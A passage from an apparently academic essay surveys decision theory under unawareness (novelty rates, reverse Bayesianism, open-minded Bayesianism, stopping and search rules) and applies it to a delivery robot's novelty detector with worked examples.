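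The main assumption is partition exchangeability, which means that records with the same group sizes are equally probable. For example, "two alike, then a different one" is as likely as "one, then two alike of another kind". The assumption is reasonable if every draw happens in the same way, because the agent cannot tell unseen kinds apart and the order gives her no information.

Schipper adds three more conditions. The agent rules out no record in advance. Her probability that a known kind will recur depends only on how often it has appeared and how many draws there have been. Her probability of something new depends only on the number of kinds so far and the number of draws. Using a theorem of Zabell's, Schipper shows that an expected-utility maximiser who meets these conditions must follow a rule with two parameters, α and θ. After *T* draws that showed *K* kinds, with kind *j* appearing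 *n*ⱼ times:

P(next is new) = (α*K* + θ) / (*T* + θ)

P(next is kind *j*) = (*n*ⱼ − α) / (*T* + θ)

Here α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α.

For positive θ, the rule works like drawing balls from an urn, where each ball's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. The urn starts with one black ball of weight θ, which stands for something new. When the agent draws a coloured ball, she returns it with another of the same colour. When she draws a black ball, she returns it with another black ball of weight α and a ball of a new colour of weight 1 − α. So a high θ makes novelty likely at the start, and a high α makes each novelty a stronger sign of more to come.

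Suppose a delivery robot has come across ten objects of four kinds, which appeared five, three, one and one times. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the black balls weigh 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, the balls for the most common kind weigh 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, and the whole urn weighs 11. The next object is of a new kind with probability 3/11, or about 27%, and of the most common kind with probability 4.5/11, or about 41%.

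The rule does not determine α and θ, but Schipper shows how to recover them from an agent's bets. Suppose the agent has drawn one object of one kind and then two of another, and values money in proportion to its amount. If she would pay at most 50p for a bet that returns £1 when the next object is of a new kind, and at most 12.5p for one that returns £1 when it is of the first kind, then α must be 0.5 and θ 1. These values describe her beliefs, which may be inaccurate.

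A long record would help show which values of α and θ are more accurate. By Schipper's formulas, an agent with α = 0.5 and θ = 1 expects about 5 kinds in 10 draws and 69 in 1,000. With α = 0 and θ = 1, which gives a rule that De Morgan proposed in 1838, she expects about 3 kinds in 10 draws and only 7 or 8 in 1,000. An engineer with a log of 1,000 objects could easily tell which prediction was closer to the actual count, but a log of ten would be little use.

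### The value of a flag at different novelty rates

Schipper does not discuss detectors, but his novelty rate can replace the 1% at which the earlier detector's flags were right about 14% of the time. If the detector still flags 80% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones, the robot's 3/11 gives:

P(new | flag) = (0.8 × 3/11) / (0.8 × 3/11 + 0.05 × 8/11) = 2.4 / 2.8 ≈ 86%

The table repeats the calculation for other records and parameters, always with the same detector.

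| Basis for the novelty rate | P(next is new) | P(new, given a flag) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed earlier | 1% | 14% |
| 10 draws, 4 kinds, α = 0.5, θ = 1 | 27% | 86% |
| 10 draws, α = 0, θ = 1 | 9% | 62% |
| 1,000 draws, 69 kinds, α = 0.5, θ = 1 | 3.5% | 37% |
| 1,000 draws, α = 0, θ = 1 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

A flagged object is therefore much more likely to be novel for a system that has just started work than for one with a long record. Even with the same record of ten objects, changing α from 0.5 to 0 lowers that probability from 86% to 62%, and the robot has almost no evidence about which α is right.

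The calculation also assumes that the robot has counted its kinds correctly, which it cannot do from flags alone. If someone identifies each flagged object, the robot can correct its false alarms, but it will still mistake any novelty the detector misses for a familiar kind. If the detector missed one of the four kinds, the robot would calculate a novelty rate of 2.5/11, or 23%, instead of 27%. The error grows if the detector keeps missing the same sorts of thing.

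### When the record misleads

Exchangeability makes the order of the draws irrelevant. If each kind is a letter, the records ABCDAAAABB and AAAAABBBCD both contain groups of five, three, one and one, so both give a novelty rate of 3/11. But a robot with the second record saw only two kinds in its first eight draws and then two new ones in a row, perhaps because it had just left a suburb for farmland. It should probably expect more novelty than a robot with the first record, but the rule cannot account for the change.

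An opponent who chooses the inputs could do more damage. Suppose he limits the robot's first 1,000 objects to four kinds. The robot's novelty rate drops to 3/1,001, and a flag on the next object indicates novelty with a probability of less than 5%. If he then introduces something new, the robot will probably dismiss the flag. He might also pick a novelty that the detector tends to miss. Schipper's model has no opponent, and these cases only apply his formula to conditions it was not designed for.

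Schipper acknowledges that exchangeability depends on one's perspective. An inventor will insist that the circumstances of her discovery were unique, while an agency that funds hundreds of laboratories may reasonably treat them all alike. He also accepts that some discoveries change the world so much that the past is no longer a guide to the future.

Another limitation is that his agent expects novelties from the outset and must believe that they will never run out. This assumption suits a robot on public roads better than one in a warehouse that stocks 200 products. The model also cannot describe someone who becomes aware of her unawareness only when the first surprise arrives.

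The economist Ulrich Witt objected that Zabell's earlier work covers only the mildest sort of novelty, where everyone knows in advance what the possible outcomes are and what they mean. Schipper replies that the agent does not know the possible outcomes, since she has no names for them, but he concedes that his model does not cover what they mean. The robot can assign a probability to "something new" without knowing whether it will be dangerous.

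### Making room for a new possibility

Once the agent can describe the new possibility, she has to assign it some probability, taken from other possibilities. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose taking it from all the old possibilities in proportion to their previous probabilities.

Suppose the tenant from the earlier example gives a probability of 0.6 to a rent rise and 0.4 to no rise. Then she realises that the owner might sell the flat, and gives that a probability of 0.2. She scales the other two down to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. If she later learns that the owner will not sell, ordinary conditioning returns them to 0.6 and 0.4, hence the name reverse Bayesianism. In symbols, if *c* gives her probabilities before the discovery and *c*′ gives them afterwards, then for any two old possibilities *X* and *Y*:

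*c*(*X*) / *c*(*Y*) = *c*′(*X*) / *c*′(*Y*)

The rule does not settle how much the new possibility should get. The tenant could have chosen 0.02 or 0.9 instead of 0.2.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. They start with the acts an agent could perform and the consequences she knows of. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If she discovers a third consequence, as Europeans did when syphilis became a possible result of sex, there are nine states. If she discovers a third act, such as trading in a newly invented financial option, there are eight, because each old state splits in two.

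They apply the same proportional shift when an agent learns that a familiar act can have a familiar consequence she had thought it could not have. French doctors in Panama, for example, stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about both the act and yellow fever, but did not realise that the two were connected, because the mosquitoes carrying the fever were breeding in the water.

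Schipper's two-parameter rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism. If the robot's eleventh object is of a new kind, the probabilities of its two most common kinds fall from 4.5/11 and 2.5/11 to 4.5/12 and 2.5/12, so their ratio stays at 9 to 5. Schipper shows that exchangeability alone does not guarantee reverse Bayesianism. A non-exchangeable rule that Kuipers proposed in 1973 violates it, because each discovery makes common kinds slightly more probable relative to rare ones.

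### Counterexamples

The main objection to reverse Bayesianism is that a new possibility may affect some old possibilities more than others. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, recounts an example from Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You assign probability 1/2 to the singer being Bob and 1/2 to it being the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so the probability that the singer is *a tenant* is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the ratios between your old probabilities must stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the probability that the singer is the other tenant must be 0.

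One can avoid this by preserving ratios only between the most specific old possibilities, here "Bob" and "the landlord". This is close to Karni and Vierø's original rule, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to it as well. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give a probability of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have if you had known about all four from the start. But this makes "liberal" twice as probable as "conservative", when before they were equally probable.

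This works only if your original probabilities came from treating every label alike. If you had based them on a survey of Jan's neighbours, splitting the liberals in two would give you no reason to think there were more of them.

Steele and Stefánsson's counterexample in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* does not depend on treating labels alike. In it, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair, not merely good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which had not crossed your mind. This innocent explanation changes what your old evidence supports, so an affair now seems less likely *relative to* their being merely good friends.

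Experimental evidence suggests that people follow reverse Bayesianism in some conditions and abandon it in others. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants did not systematically depart from the rule when the world after an unforeseen change still contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their whole picture of the old world. These findings don't establish how people should revise their beliefs, but it seems sensible to rely less on old ratios when the process that produced them may have stopped.

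### Six arguments and three answers

Pettigrew takes six philosophical arguments for conditioning on new evidence and works out what each implies when an agent's awareness grows instead. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but they support three different rules for awareness growth.

Two of the arguments compare plans for updating, one by how useful the resulting decisions would be and the other by how accurate the resulting beliefs would be. The agent uses her prior to calculate how well each plan would do on average. She can do this for evidence because each world on her list determines what evidence she would get there, but none determines how her awareness will grow, so she cannot do it for plans that respond to such growth. These arguments therefore allow her to adopt any new probabilities when her awareness grows.

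According to two other arguments, the agent's prior must be a weighted average of the probabilities she might later adopt. The first is that otherwise a bookmaker can offer her bets now and later that together lose money whatever happens. The second is that otherwise some alternative set of beliefs would be more accurate in every case. But this requirement rules out very little. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. You plan to lower the probability of "left" to 5/12 if you learn to tell socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you learn to tell two sorts of conservative apart. Neither change makes sense, but the plan meets the requirement because 5/12 and 7/12 average to 1/2.

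The remaining two use the prior directly to calculate which new probabilities would do best. When an old possibility splits into finer ones, they require the agent to keep her old probabilities unchanged. This would forbid assigning 1/4 to each of Jan's four possible positions, which Pettigrew considers too strict. When the new possibility falls outside all the old ones, the calculation fails because the old possibilities no longer cover every case, and again any new probabilities are allowed.

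Pettigrew thinks that an agent is bound by her prior only while she still sees the world through it, and that discovering a new possibility can make her stop. Suppose you assign probability 1/3 each to Jan being liberal, centrist or conservative, and then realise that she might be a leftist. With those probabilities, you would pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if Jan is liberal, and the same for centrist and for conservative. If you bought all three bets, you would at best break even, and you would lose £3 if Jan is a leftist. Seeing this gives you a reason to change your probabilities, but it doesn't determine what the new ones should be.

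If Pettigrew is right, two agents with the same prior could make the same discovery and rationally arrive at different probabilities. Designers who want to predict how a machine will respond to a discovery would have to choose a rule for it, since the standard arguments do not supply one.

### Using the same evidence twice

A flagged input can lead someone to think of a new hypothesis and may then seem to support it. Whether it can properly do both is an old problem. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that once an agent has conditioned on some evidence, conditioning on it again changes nothing. So old evidence apparently can't support a new theory, although it often seems to have done so in the history of science.

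Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella. Her two hypotheses are that the kitchen is clean, with 1% of dishes infected, and that it is unclean, with 20% infected. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, if the kitchen is clean, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is unclean. If she began with equal probabilities for the two hypotheses, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is unclean.

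But 0.00032 is also very small, so she wonders whether the test strips were contaminated. If they were, every test would come back positive, and the probability of her results would be 1. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors in retrospect, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen.

Equal priors give the contamination hypothesis a generous starting probability. If she thinks that only one batch of strips in 100 is contaminated, the hypothesis still has a probability of about 98% after the results. If she thinks it is one in 10,000, the probability is about 38%. She has to choose this prior after seeing the results, and it is difficult to keep them from influencing her choice.

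Wenmackers and Romeijn accept using the evidence again. The five positive results were just as likely on the hypothesis of contaminated strips before anyone had thought of it. However, one can always invent a hypothesis that fits the evidence perfectly. After ten tosses of a coin, someone might suggest that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. That hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of 1, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin, so even a retrospective prior of 1% would rise to 91%. The obvious reply is that 1% is far too high, because before the tosses there was no reason to favor that sequence over the other 1,023. The hypotheses that would have competed with contaminated strips are much harder to count.

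### Open-minded Bayesianism

To do these calculations, the inspector needs a way to add a hypothesis without starting again. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose *open-minded Bayesianism*, in which an agent keeps a catch-all for every hypothesis she has not formulated. It has a prior τ to which she assigns no number. When she thinks of a new hypothesis *H*, she "shaves it off" the catch-all:

τ = P(*H*) + τ′

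Here τ′ is the prior of the smaller catch-all that remains. She also can't assign a probability to her evidence given the catch-all, so she can't calculate the absolute probability of any hypothesis. But the unknown terms cancel when she compares two explicit hypotheses, which is how the inspector gets the figure of 3,125.

This is the "vocal" version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal. In the "silent" version, the agent leaves out the catch-all and states every probability conditional on one of her explicit hypotheses being true. They recommend a hybrid in which she stays silent until a new hypothesis arrives, becomes vocal while she gives it a prior and recalculates, and then goes silent again. They admit that she never commits to how likely her list is to contain the truth.

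All the versions preserve the ratios between old hypotheses, as reverse Bayesianism requires. The inspector still considers "unclean kitchen, good strips" over three million times as probable as "clean kitchen, good strips". But her probability that the kitchen is clean, whatever the state of the strips, can change a great deal. Before she considered that the strips might be contaminated, it was about one in three million. If they probably are, her tests provide almost no evidence about the kitchen, and with equal priors her probability returns to about 50%. The new possibility has undermined the old evidence, as it did with the surprise party. So the rule gives a sensible result for her carefully defined hypotheses, but it would give a very poor one for the plain statements "the kitchen is clean" and "the kitchen is unclean".

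### When an open mind still finds the truth

If a standard Bayesian agent has a fixed, finite list of hypotheses and one of them is true, her forecasts will converge to the right ones with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, ask whether this guarantee still holds when new hypotheses can arrive at any time. It holds if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving. If false ones keep arriving forever, her forecasts may never converge to the right ones, even if the true hypothesis is on her list.

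The silent version fails in the simplest way. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent already has this hypothesis. New hypotheses keep arriving, each predicting that the next toss is certain to be tails, and she gives each one 15% of her total probability. Each time, her forecast for tails is at least 15%, when it should be 10%.

Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the hybrid version can also fail when the catch-all has a definite prior, even though new hypotheses then have to share a limited supply of probability. Suppose that the coin is fair, and that each new hypothesis fits all the past tosses perfectly but makes a biased forecast of the next one. The first takes half the supply, the second takes a quarter, and so on. Each toss halves the probability that the older hypotheses give to the whole sequence so far, while a perfectly fitting newcomer gives it a probability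 of 1. If each newcomer is introduced after a few more tosses than the last, its better fit can make up for its smaller prior, and the forecast is distorted again and again. The philosopher John Earman had worried about the opposite problem, that later theories would start with too little probability to compete.

Their remedy is to stop old evidence from counting for or against a new hypothesis. The agent treats each newcomer as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as she did:

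P(past data | new hypothesis) = the agent's own probability for the past data

The new hypothesis then enters with a posterior equal to its prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that if the supply of prior probability is also limited, the agent's forecasts of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities after the true hypothesis enters, again with probability 1. They leave open whether the same holds for forecasts about the whole future.

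The guarantee has a drawback. If the inspector gives contaminated strips a prior of 1%, their probability stays at 1% despite the five positive tests that made her think of them. Each further positive test multiplies their odds against an unclean kitchen by five, so she needs three more before contaminated strips become the likelier explanation. Someone who trusted her original reasoning would have reached 98% without ordering another dish. She could do better by testing a strip on something sterile, which would distinguish the two hypotheses without relying on the old results.

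In Schipper's rule, the first sighting of a new kind of object adds 1 − α to the weight of that kind, which is less than the 1 that each later sighting adds. With α = 0.5, the goat that made the robot's owner add "goat" to the list counts half as much as the next goat. The comparison is loose, because a kind of object is not a hypothesis about how data arise.

Neither Wenmackers and Romeijn nor Sterkenburg and de Heide specify when an agent should look for new hypotheses, though both pairs suggest that a poor fit between the data and the current hypotheses could trigger the search. A flag could serve as that trigger. But a detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs will keep producing false alarms for as long as it runs. An engineer who invented a new hypothesis to explain each false alarm, and counted the input that suggested the hypothesis as evidence for it, would produce the kind of endless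 stream of hypotheses that can prevent convergence.

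## What should an agent do between a flag and an explanation?

A good explanation of a flag may take days to find, and the delivery robot from the earlier example has to do something in the meantime. It can stop, carry on and assign some value to whatever triggered the flag, or look for an explanation. Economists and computer scientists have studied the last two options without discussing novelty detectors, so applying their results to flags is an inference.

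### Stopping

The engineer C. K. Chow derived the basic rule for stopping in 1957 and 1970, in work on character recognition. A machine that reads printed characters can either label a character or reject it and leave it to a person. Let an error cost *c*ₑ, a rejection *c*ᵣ and a correct label nothing. On average, labelling costs *c*ₑ times the probability that the best label is wrong, so the machine should reject the character *x* when

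1 − maxₖ P(*k* | *x*) > *c*ᵣ / *c*ₑ

If an error costs 100 and a rejection costs 5, the machine should label a character only when it is at least 95% sure.

This rule is the best possible if the probabilities are right, which they are not when a classifier meets a novelty. The classifier that is 98% sure the airplane is a dog will not reject it. But the same reasoning works with the probability of novelty in place of the probability of error. Suppose that stopping costs the robot 5, and that carrying on costs nothing if the object ahead is familiar and 100 if it is new. If *p* is the probability that the object is new, the robot should stop when

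100 · *p* > 5, or in other words when *p* > 5%

In the earlier example where 1% of inputs were novel, the probability of novelty was about 14% after a flag and 0.2% without one. The robot should therefore stop at every flagged object and no others, even though six flags in seven are false alarms. Over 10,000 objects, its 575 stops add 2,875 to its loss and the 20 novelties it misses add 2,000, for a total of 4,875. The total would be 10,000 if it ignored the flags and 50,000 if it stopped at every object.

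A flag does not always justify stopping. For the robot whose long record suggested that only one object in a thousand would be new, a flag raised the probability of novelty to just 1.6%, so it should drive on. The opponent who showed the robot only four kinds of object in its first 1,000 draws lowered that probability to 4.6%, which is barely low enough for the robot to drive into whatever he puts in front of it next.

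The figure of 100 is the hardest part of the calculation to defend, because it puts a value on something nobody has described. It has to cover plastic bags, which the robot could safely drive over, as well as fallen power cables. But the figure doesn't need to be precise. With this detector and a 1% rate of novelty, stopping at flags and only at flags is best as long as the loss from meeting a novelty is between about 36 and 2,356, so an engineer unsure whether to use 50 or 500 doesn't need to decide.

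The 5 is also a guess. It may be reasonable on a pavement, but not on a level crossing with a train coming. A robot that doesn't recognise what is in front of it may also not realise that it is somewhere it shouldn't stop.

### A value for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) extends their theory of growing awareness to an agent who expects surprises and has some attitude towards them. Their example is a choice between two medicines for the same condition. One has been in use for some time, while the other did better in tests but is new, so it may have unforeseen long-term effects. Each medicine can succeed, fail or lead to *x*, which stands for "none of the above".

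As in their earlier theory, a state specifies what each act would lead to, so two medicines with three possible results give nine states:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | success | failure | success | failure | *x* | *x* | success | failure | *x* |
| New medicine | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | *x* | *x* | *x* |

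The agent can describe states 1 to 4 completely and states 5 to 9 only in part. Listing the partly described states separately is more useful than combining them in a single catch-all column, because it records which medicine has the unexpected outcome. A patient who trusts the old medicine can give states 5, 6 and 9 a probability of zero and still give states 7 and 8 a positive probability.

Karni and Vierø infer an agent's beliefs and values from her choices among bets, so they require that people be able to settle every bet once the outcome is known. They can allow a bet that pays £10 in state 7, but not one that pays *x* in state 1, because both medicines have succeeded in that state and there is no unforeseen consequence to deliver. In states 5 to 9 somebody has discovered an unforeseen consequence, so a bet can promise to deliver it, whatever it turns out to be. The agent can therefore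 have preferences about bets that pay *x* in those five states, but not about a bet that pays *x* for certain. This is one reason why Karni and Vierø do not add *x* to the list of outcomes in a standard model, which would require the agent to compare "*x* for certain" with everything else.

They prove that an agent who satisfies seven axioms, most of them familiar from expected utility theory, chooses as if she had a probability for every state, a utility *u* for every known consequence, and one more number, *u*\*(*x*), for the unknown. The value of a medicine *m* is then

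U(*m*) = Σ P(*m* leads to *c*) · *u*(*c*) + P(*m* leads to *x*) · *u*\*(*x*)

where the sum covers the known consequences *c*. One of the axioms is there to keep *u*\*(*x*) the same for every act. It requires that the agent's preferences about what happens in the partly described states not depend on what would happen in the others.

Here is the choice with some invented probabilities:

| | Success | Failure | Something unforeseen |
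|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| New medicine | 80% | 15% | 5% |

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the old medicine is worth 0.7 and the new one is worth 0.8 + 0.05 · *u*\*(*x*). The new medicine is better only if *u*\*(*x*) is greater than −2, which is twice as far below failure as success is above it. A patient who expects a rash at worst should probably take the new medicine, but one who fears liver damage perhaps shouldn't. The probability of a surprise matters as much as its value. If the new medicine failed 19% of the time and surprised people only 1% of the time, it would be better whenever *u*\*(*x*) was greater than −10.

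Under a theory without *x*, a patient should take the new medicine whatever she fears, because it succeeds more often. Karni and Vierø use this difference to detect awareness of unawareness. Suppose a patient would rather bet on the new medicine's success than on the old one's, but takes the old one. She must be considering something other than success and failure. With the probabilities in the table, her choice would also show that her *u*\*(*x*) is below −2. One could give the same test to a machine with a planner without asking about its subjective experience.

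The theory doesn't recommend a value for *u*\*(*x*). Karni and Vierø treat it as a measure of how much the unknown frightens or excites someone, which a person can't really be mistaken about. The 100 in the stopping rule is the same kind of number with its sign reversed, but an engineer can be badly mistaken about it.

The probability of further surprises can also change after a discovery. Suppose the new medicine turns out to affect people's sense of smell. The list of known consequences now has three items, *x* covers a little less than before, and the nine states become sixteen. Reverse Bayesianism applies separately to the states the patient could already describe and to those she could describe only in part, but it leaves open how much probability she should keep for the next surprise. Karni and Vierø allow this probability to shrink, as it did when explorers filled in the map of the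 Earth, or to grow, as it did when the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA raised new questions.

Under Schipper's rule for new kinds of object, meeting a new kind can also either raise or lower the probability that the next object will be of a new kind. If the robot that has seen ten objects of four kinds now meets a fifth kind, that probability rises from 27% to 29% with α = 0.5 and falls from 9% to 8% with α = 0.

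### Several unknowns and many periods

Assigning a single value to every possible surprise is crude. Sildenafil was in trials for angina when an unexpected side effect led to its development as Viagra. A drug developer may look forward to such surprises while dreading others. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, lets the value of the unknown depend on both the act and the state.

In her example, two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions, but a patient associates one with pleasant surprises and the other with nasty ones. He prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that he prefers vaccination to no vaccination and also the reverse. Allowing two values for the unknown removes the contradiction.

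This flexibility makes the model harder to test. Vierø gives a test that can show whether someone has more than one unknown in mind, but no test of this kind can show how many, because a middling surprise is always equivalent to some gamble between the best and the worst. And if every act can have its own value for the unknown, it is hard to find a choice among risky acts that the model would rule out. It would still be sensible for a robot to use at least a few different values, because an unfamiliar object on a doorstep is probably a parcel or a plant pot, while one in the road may be moving.

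The problem is harder still when the agent may make discoveries in every period, as in Vierø's (2021) *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*. With two acts and one known consequence, there are four possible states after one period, since each act leads either to the known consequence or to something new. Discoveries lengthen the list of known consequences, so the next period can have four, nine or sixteen states, depending on what the agent has discovered. After three periods there are 618 possible histories, compared with 64 if the list could never grow.

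The agent can describe most of these histories only as "some things I don't know about yet will have happened". She can make a plan that covers them, but Vierø points out that no such plan is sure to still be the best one when the agent has to act. Vierø's agent is consistent looking forward but not looking back. After a discovery, she may drop the plan and still think it was right given what she was aware of when she made it. An agent that has bound itself to a policy in advance may not be free to drop it.

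### An aversion to ignorance

An agent may also be unaware of the causes of an outcome it can easily describe. *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2018) describes an oil trader who can think of only two things that might affect the price of oil in six months, peace or war in the Middle East. Either way, she thinks the price could end up almost anywhere in a wide range. She can also bet on a racehorse called Mighty Monty, and she is sure that he will win if he has recovered from tendinitis and lose if he hasn't.

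The trader would rather have $100 if Monty wins than $100 if her oil contract pays more than $1.1 million. She would also rather have $100 if Monty loses than $100 if the contract pays no more than that. No probabilities can justify both preferences, because the first implies that Monty's winning is more likely than the big oil payout, and the second implies the opposite. Under standard theory, she is therefore irrational. Walker and Dietz think she may have a good reason, since she understands what decides the race but not what decides the price of oil.

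In the model, the agent converts each possible payoff with a function φ before averaging over the things she cannot explain. If φ is concave, meaning that each extra pound adds less than the one before, she is "ignorance averse" and prefers, among actions with the same expected payoff, those she understands better. For example, if φ is the square root, an action that pays £0 or £100 with equal probability, for reasons she cannot identify, has an average φ of (0 + 10) / 2 = 5. Since φ(25) = 5, she values the action the same as a guaranteed £25, even though it pays £50 on average.

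The same function would make the robot stop more often. If payoffs are measured from the worst case, driving into a novelty is worth 0, stopping is worth 95 and an uneventful drive is worth 100. With the square root, the robot should stop when the probability of novelty exceeds about 2.5%, instead of 5%. Whether that is wise depends on how the engineer chose the 100-point gap between the best and worst outcomes. If they made it large because novelties are poorly understood, also applying the square root would count the same worry twice.

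Walker and Dietz also assume that the agent knows the range that every payoff must fall within. That is plausible for an oil contract, but when nobody has described the object, the agent doesn't know the lowest possible payoff.

### Trees that nobody can draw in full

Karni and Vierø's nine states are still a complete list in one sense, since everything that could happen to the two medicines falls under one of them. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, doubts that an agent can generally have even this kind of complete list. He starts from decision trees, which branch at every choice and every uncertain event, and argues that real trees undergo "enlivenment", meaning that they grow new branches in ways nobody can specify in advance.

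His model for coping with it is chess. A player cannot draw the whole tree of possible moves, so she cuts it off a few moves ahead and estimates how good each of the resulting positions is. Hammond applies the same treatment to a branch where something unforeseen may happen. If η is the probability that it will, then

value of the branch = (1 − η) · value as drawn + η · estimated value of the unforeseen part

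For the robot after a flag, η is 14%, the value as drawn is 0 and the estimated value of the unforeseen part is −100. Carrying on is therefore worth −14 and stopping is worth −5, which is the same comparison as in the stopping rule. However elaborate the theory, the decision still depends on multiplying a probability by an estimated value for something the agent cannot describe.

Hammond concedes that an agent can satisfy his conditions for rationality even if its estimates are poor. A chess program can improve its estimates by playing many partly random games from a position and averaging the results, because the rules specify every legal move. Nobody can do this for an encounter with an unknown object, because the rules are also unknown.

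Hammond's one piece of practical advice is to revise the tree before every new decision. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a game to the program Deep Fritz by overlooking a checkmate in one move. He had been planning the losing queen move for five moves and had checked the line repeatedly. Hammond suggests that Kramnik was so attached to the plan that he did not look afresh at the position, where many far weaker players would have seen the threat.

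### Searching

Stopping and estimating both leave the agent as ignorant as before. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that can try to reduce its ignorance. Their starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated choice. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend on the state and the action. Their agent is unaware of some of its actions, like someone new to a video game who hasn't realised that the game responds to head movements. But it knows that it may be missing some, and it has a special action, *explore*, that sometimes reveals a new one.

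Let D(*j*, *t*) be the probability that the *t*-th attempt to explore succeeds, if *j* actions remain to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. For someone feeling for the power button on a phone, this probability goes up with each failure, because there are fewer places left to try. For a mathematician looking for a proof, it may go down, because each failure is evidence that no proof exists. If the agent tries at random, the probability stays the same.

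The agent's goal is to learn to do almost as well as if it had known all the actions from the start. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it can do this only if

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞

They also describe an algorithm that succeeds whenever the sum is infinite, even if the agent doesn't know how many actions are missing.

It is not obvious why a finite sum should be fatal, since the agent can go on exploring forever. Their example makes it clear. Suppose that D(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)², so that the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9 and the third with probability 1/16. The probability that the first *t* attempts all fail is

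(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · … · (1 − 1/(*t* + 1)²) = (*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1))

This is always more than one half. The table compares it with a search whose chances decline more slowly, as 1/(*t* + 1), so their sum is infinite.

| Attempts | Still nothing found, chances of 1/(*t* + 1)² | Still nothing found, chances of 1/(*t* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.0% |
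| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, the agent gains almost nothing after the first ten attempts, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much that action is worth.

An infinite sum can also grow too slowly to be useful. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, state that learning in a feasible amount of time requires the sum to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. The algorithm explores in each state until the sum reaches ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is the number of states and δ is the risk of failure the engineer will accept, then stops. With 10 states and a 5% risk, it would make 134 attempts in each state if every attempt had a 5% chance of success. With chances of 1/(*t* + 1), it would make about 1,220. Rong and colleagues used this framework to have a humanoid robot teach itself to walk, and it found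 several forward and backward gaits, some of them unlike anything a person would do.

These agents search for actions, but a robot that has just flagged something needs to know what it is looking at. Halpern and colleagues set that problem aside because, in their model, an agent that enters a new state can learn about it by trying the actions it knows. But the arithmetic applies to any search.

Suppose the robot has stopped at a flag, so the probability that the object is new is 14%. It can keep looking with almost no downside. Each look has a 5% chance of revealing what the object is if it is new, and reveals nothing if the flag was a false alarm. Every look that reveals nothing is therefore weak evidence of a false alarm. After 22 of these looks, the probability of novelty drops below 5%, and the robot should drive on. But if the chance of identifying a new object declines as 1/(*t* + 1)²,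 the probability of novelty never gets below about 7.5%, so the robot could look forever without having enough reason to move.

Both calculations require the robot to know how likely a search is to succeed, and Halpern and colleagues assume that their agent knows this too. They also assume that exploring leaves the agent in the same state. That assumption suits someone thinking about a chess move without a clock, but if the unknown object is rolling towards the robot, the robot will not have time for its 22 looks.

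### Asking someone who knows

Looking longer won't help much if the agent lacks the concept it needs, but a person who has the concept can often supply it in a sentence. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) gives the example of an agent that prescribes a drug and then hears from a senior pharmacologist that the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The agent had never considered the trait, let alone ruled it out, though it may already have learned a lot about the drug from the factors it knew about.

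Their agent starts out unaware of some of its actions and of some of the variables that describe its situation. An expert watches and offers a correction only when enough time has passed since its last advice, the agent has been doing badly or taking too long, and a better action was available. The expert then tells the agent, in effect, that it would have been better just now to do *a′* than *a*. If *a′* is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list of actions.

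"Just now" is deliberately vague. A full description of the situation might involve dozens of variables the agent doesn't know about, and a description in the agent's own terms might be false, because situations that look the same to the agent can call for different actions. The agent therefore records only that *a′* is better in *some* situation that matches what it could observe, which will remain true whatever it discovers later.

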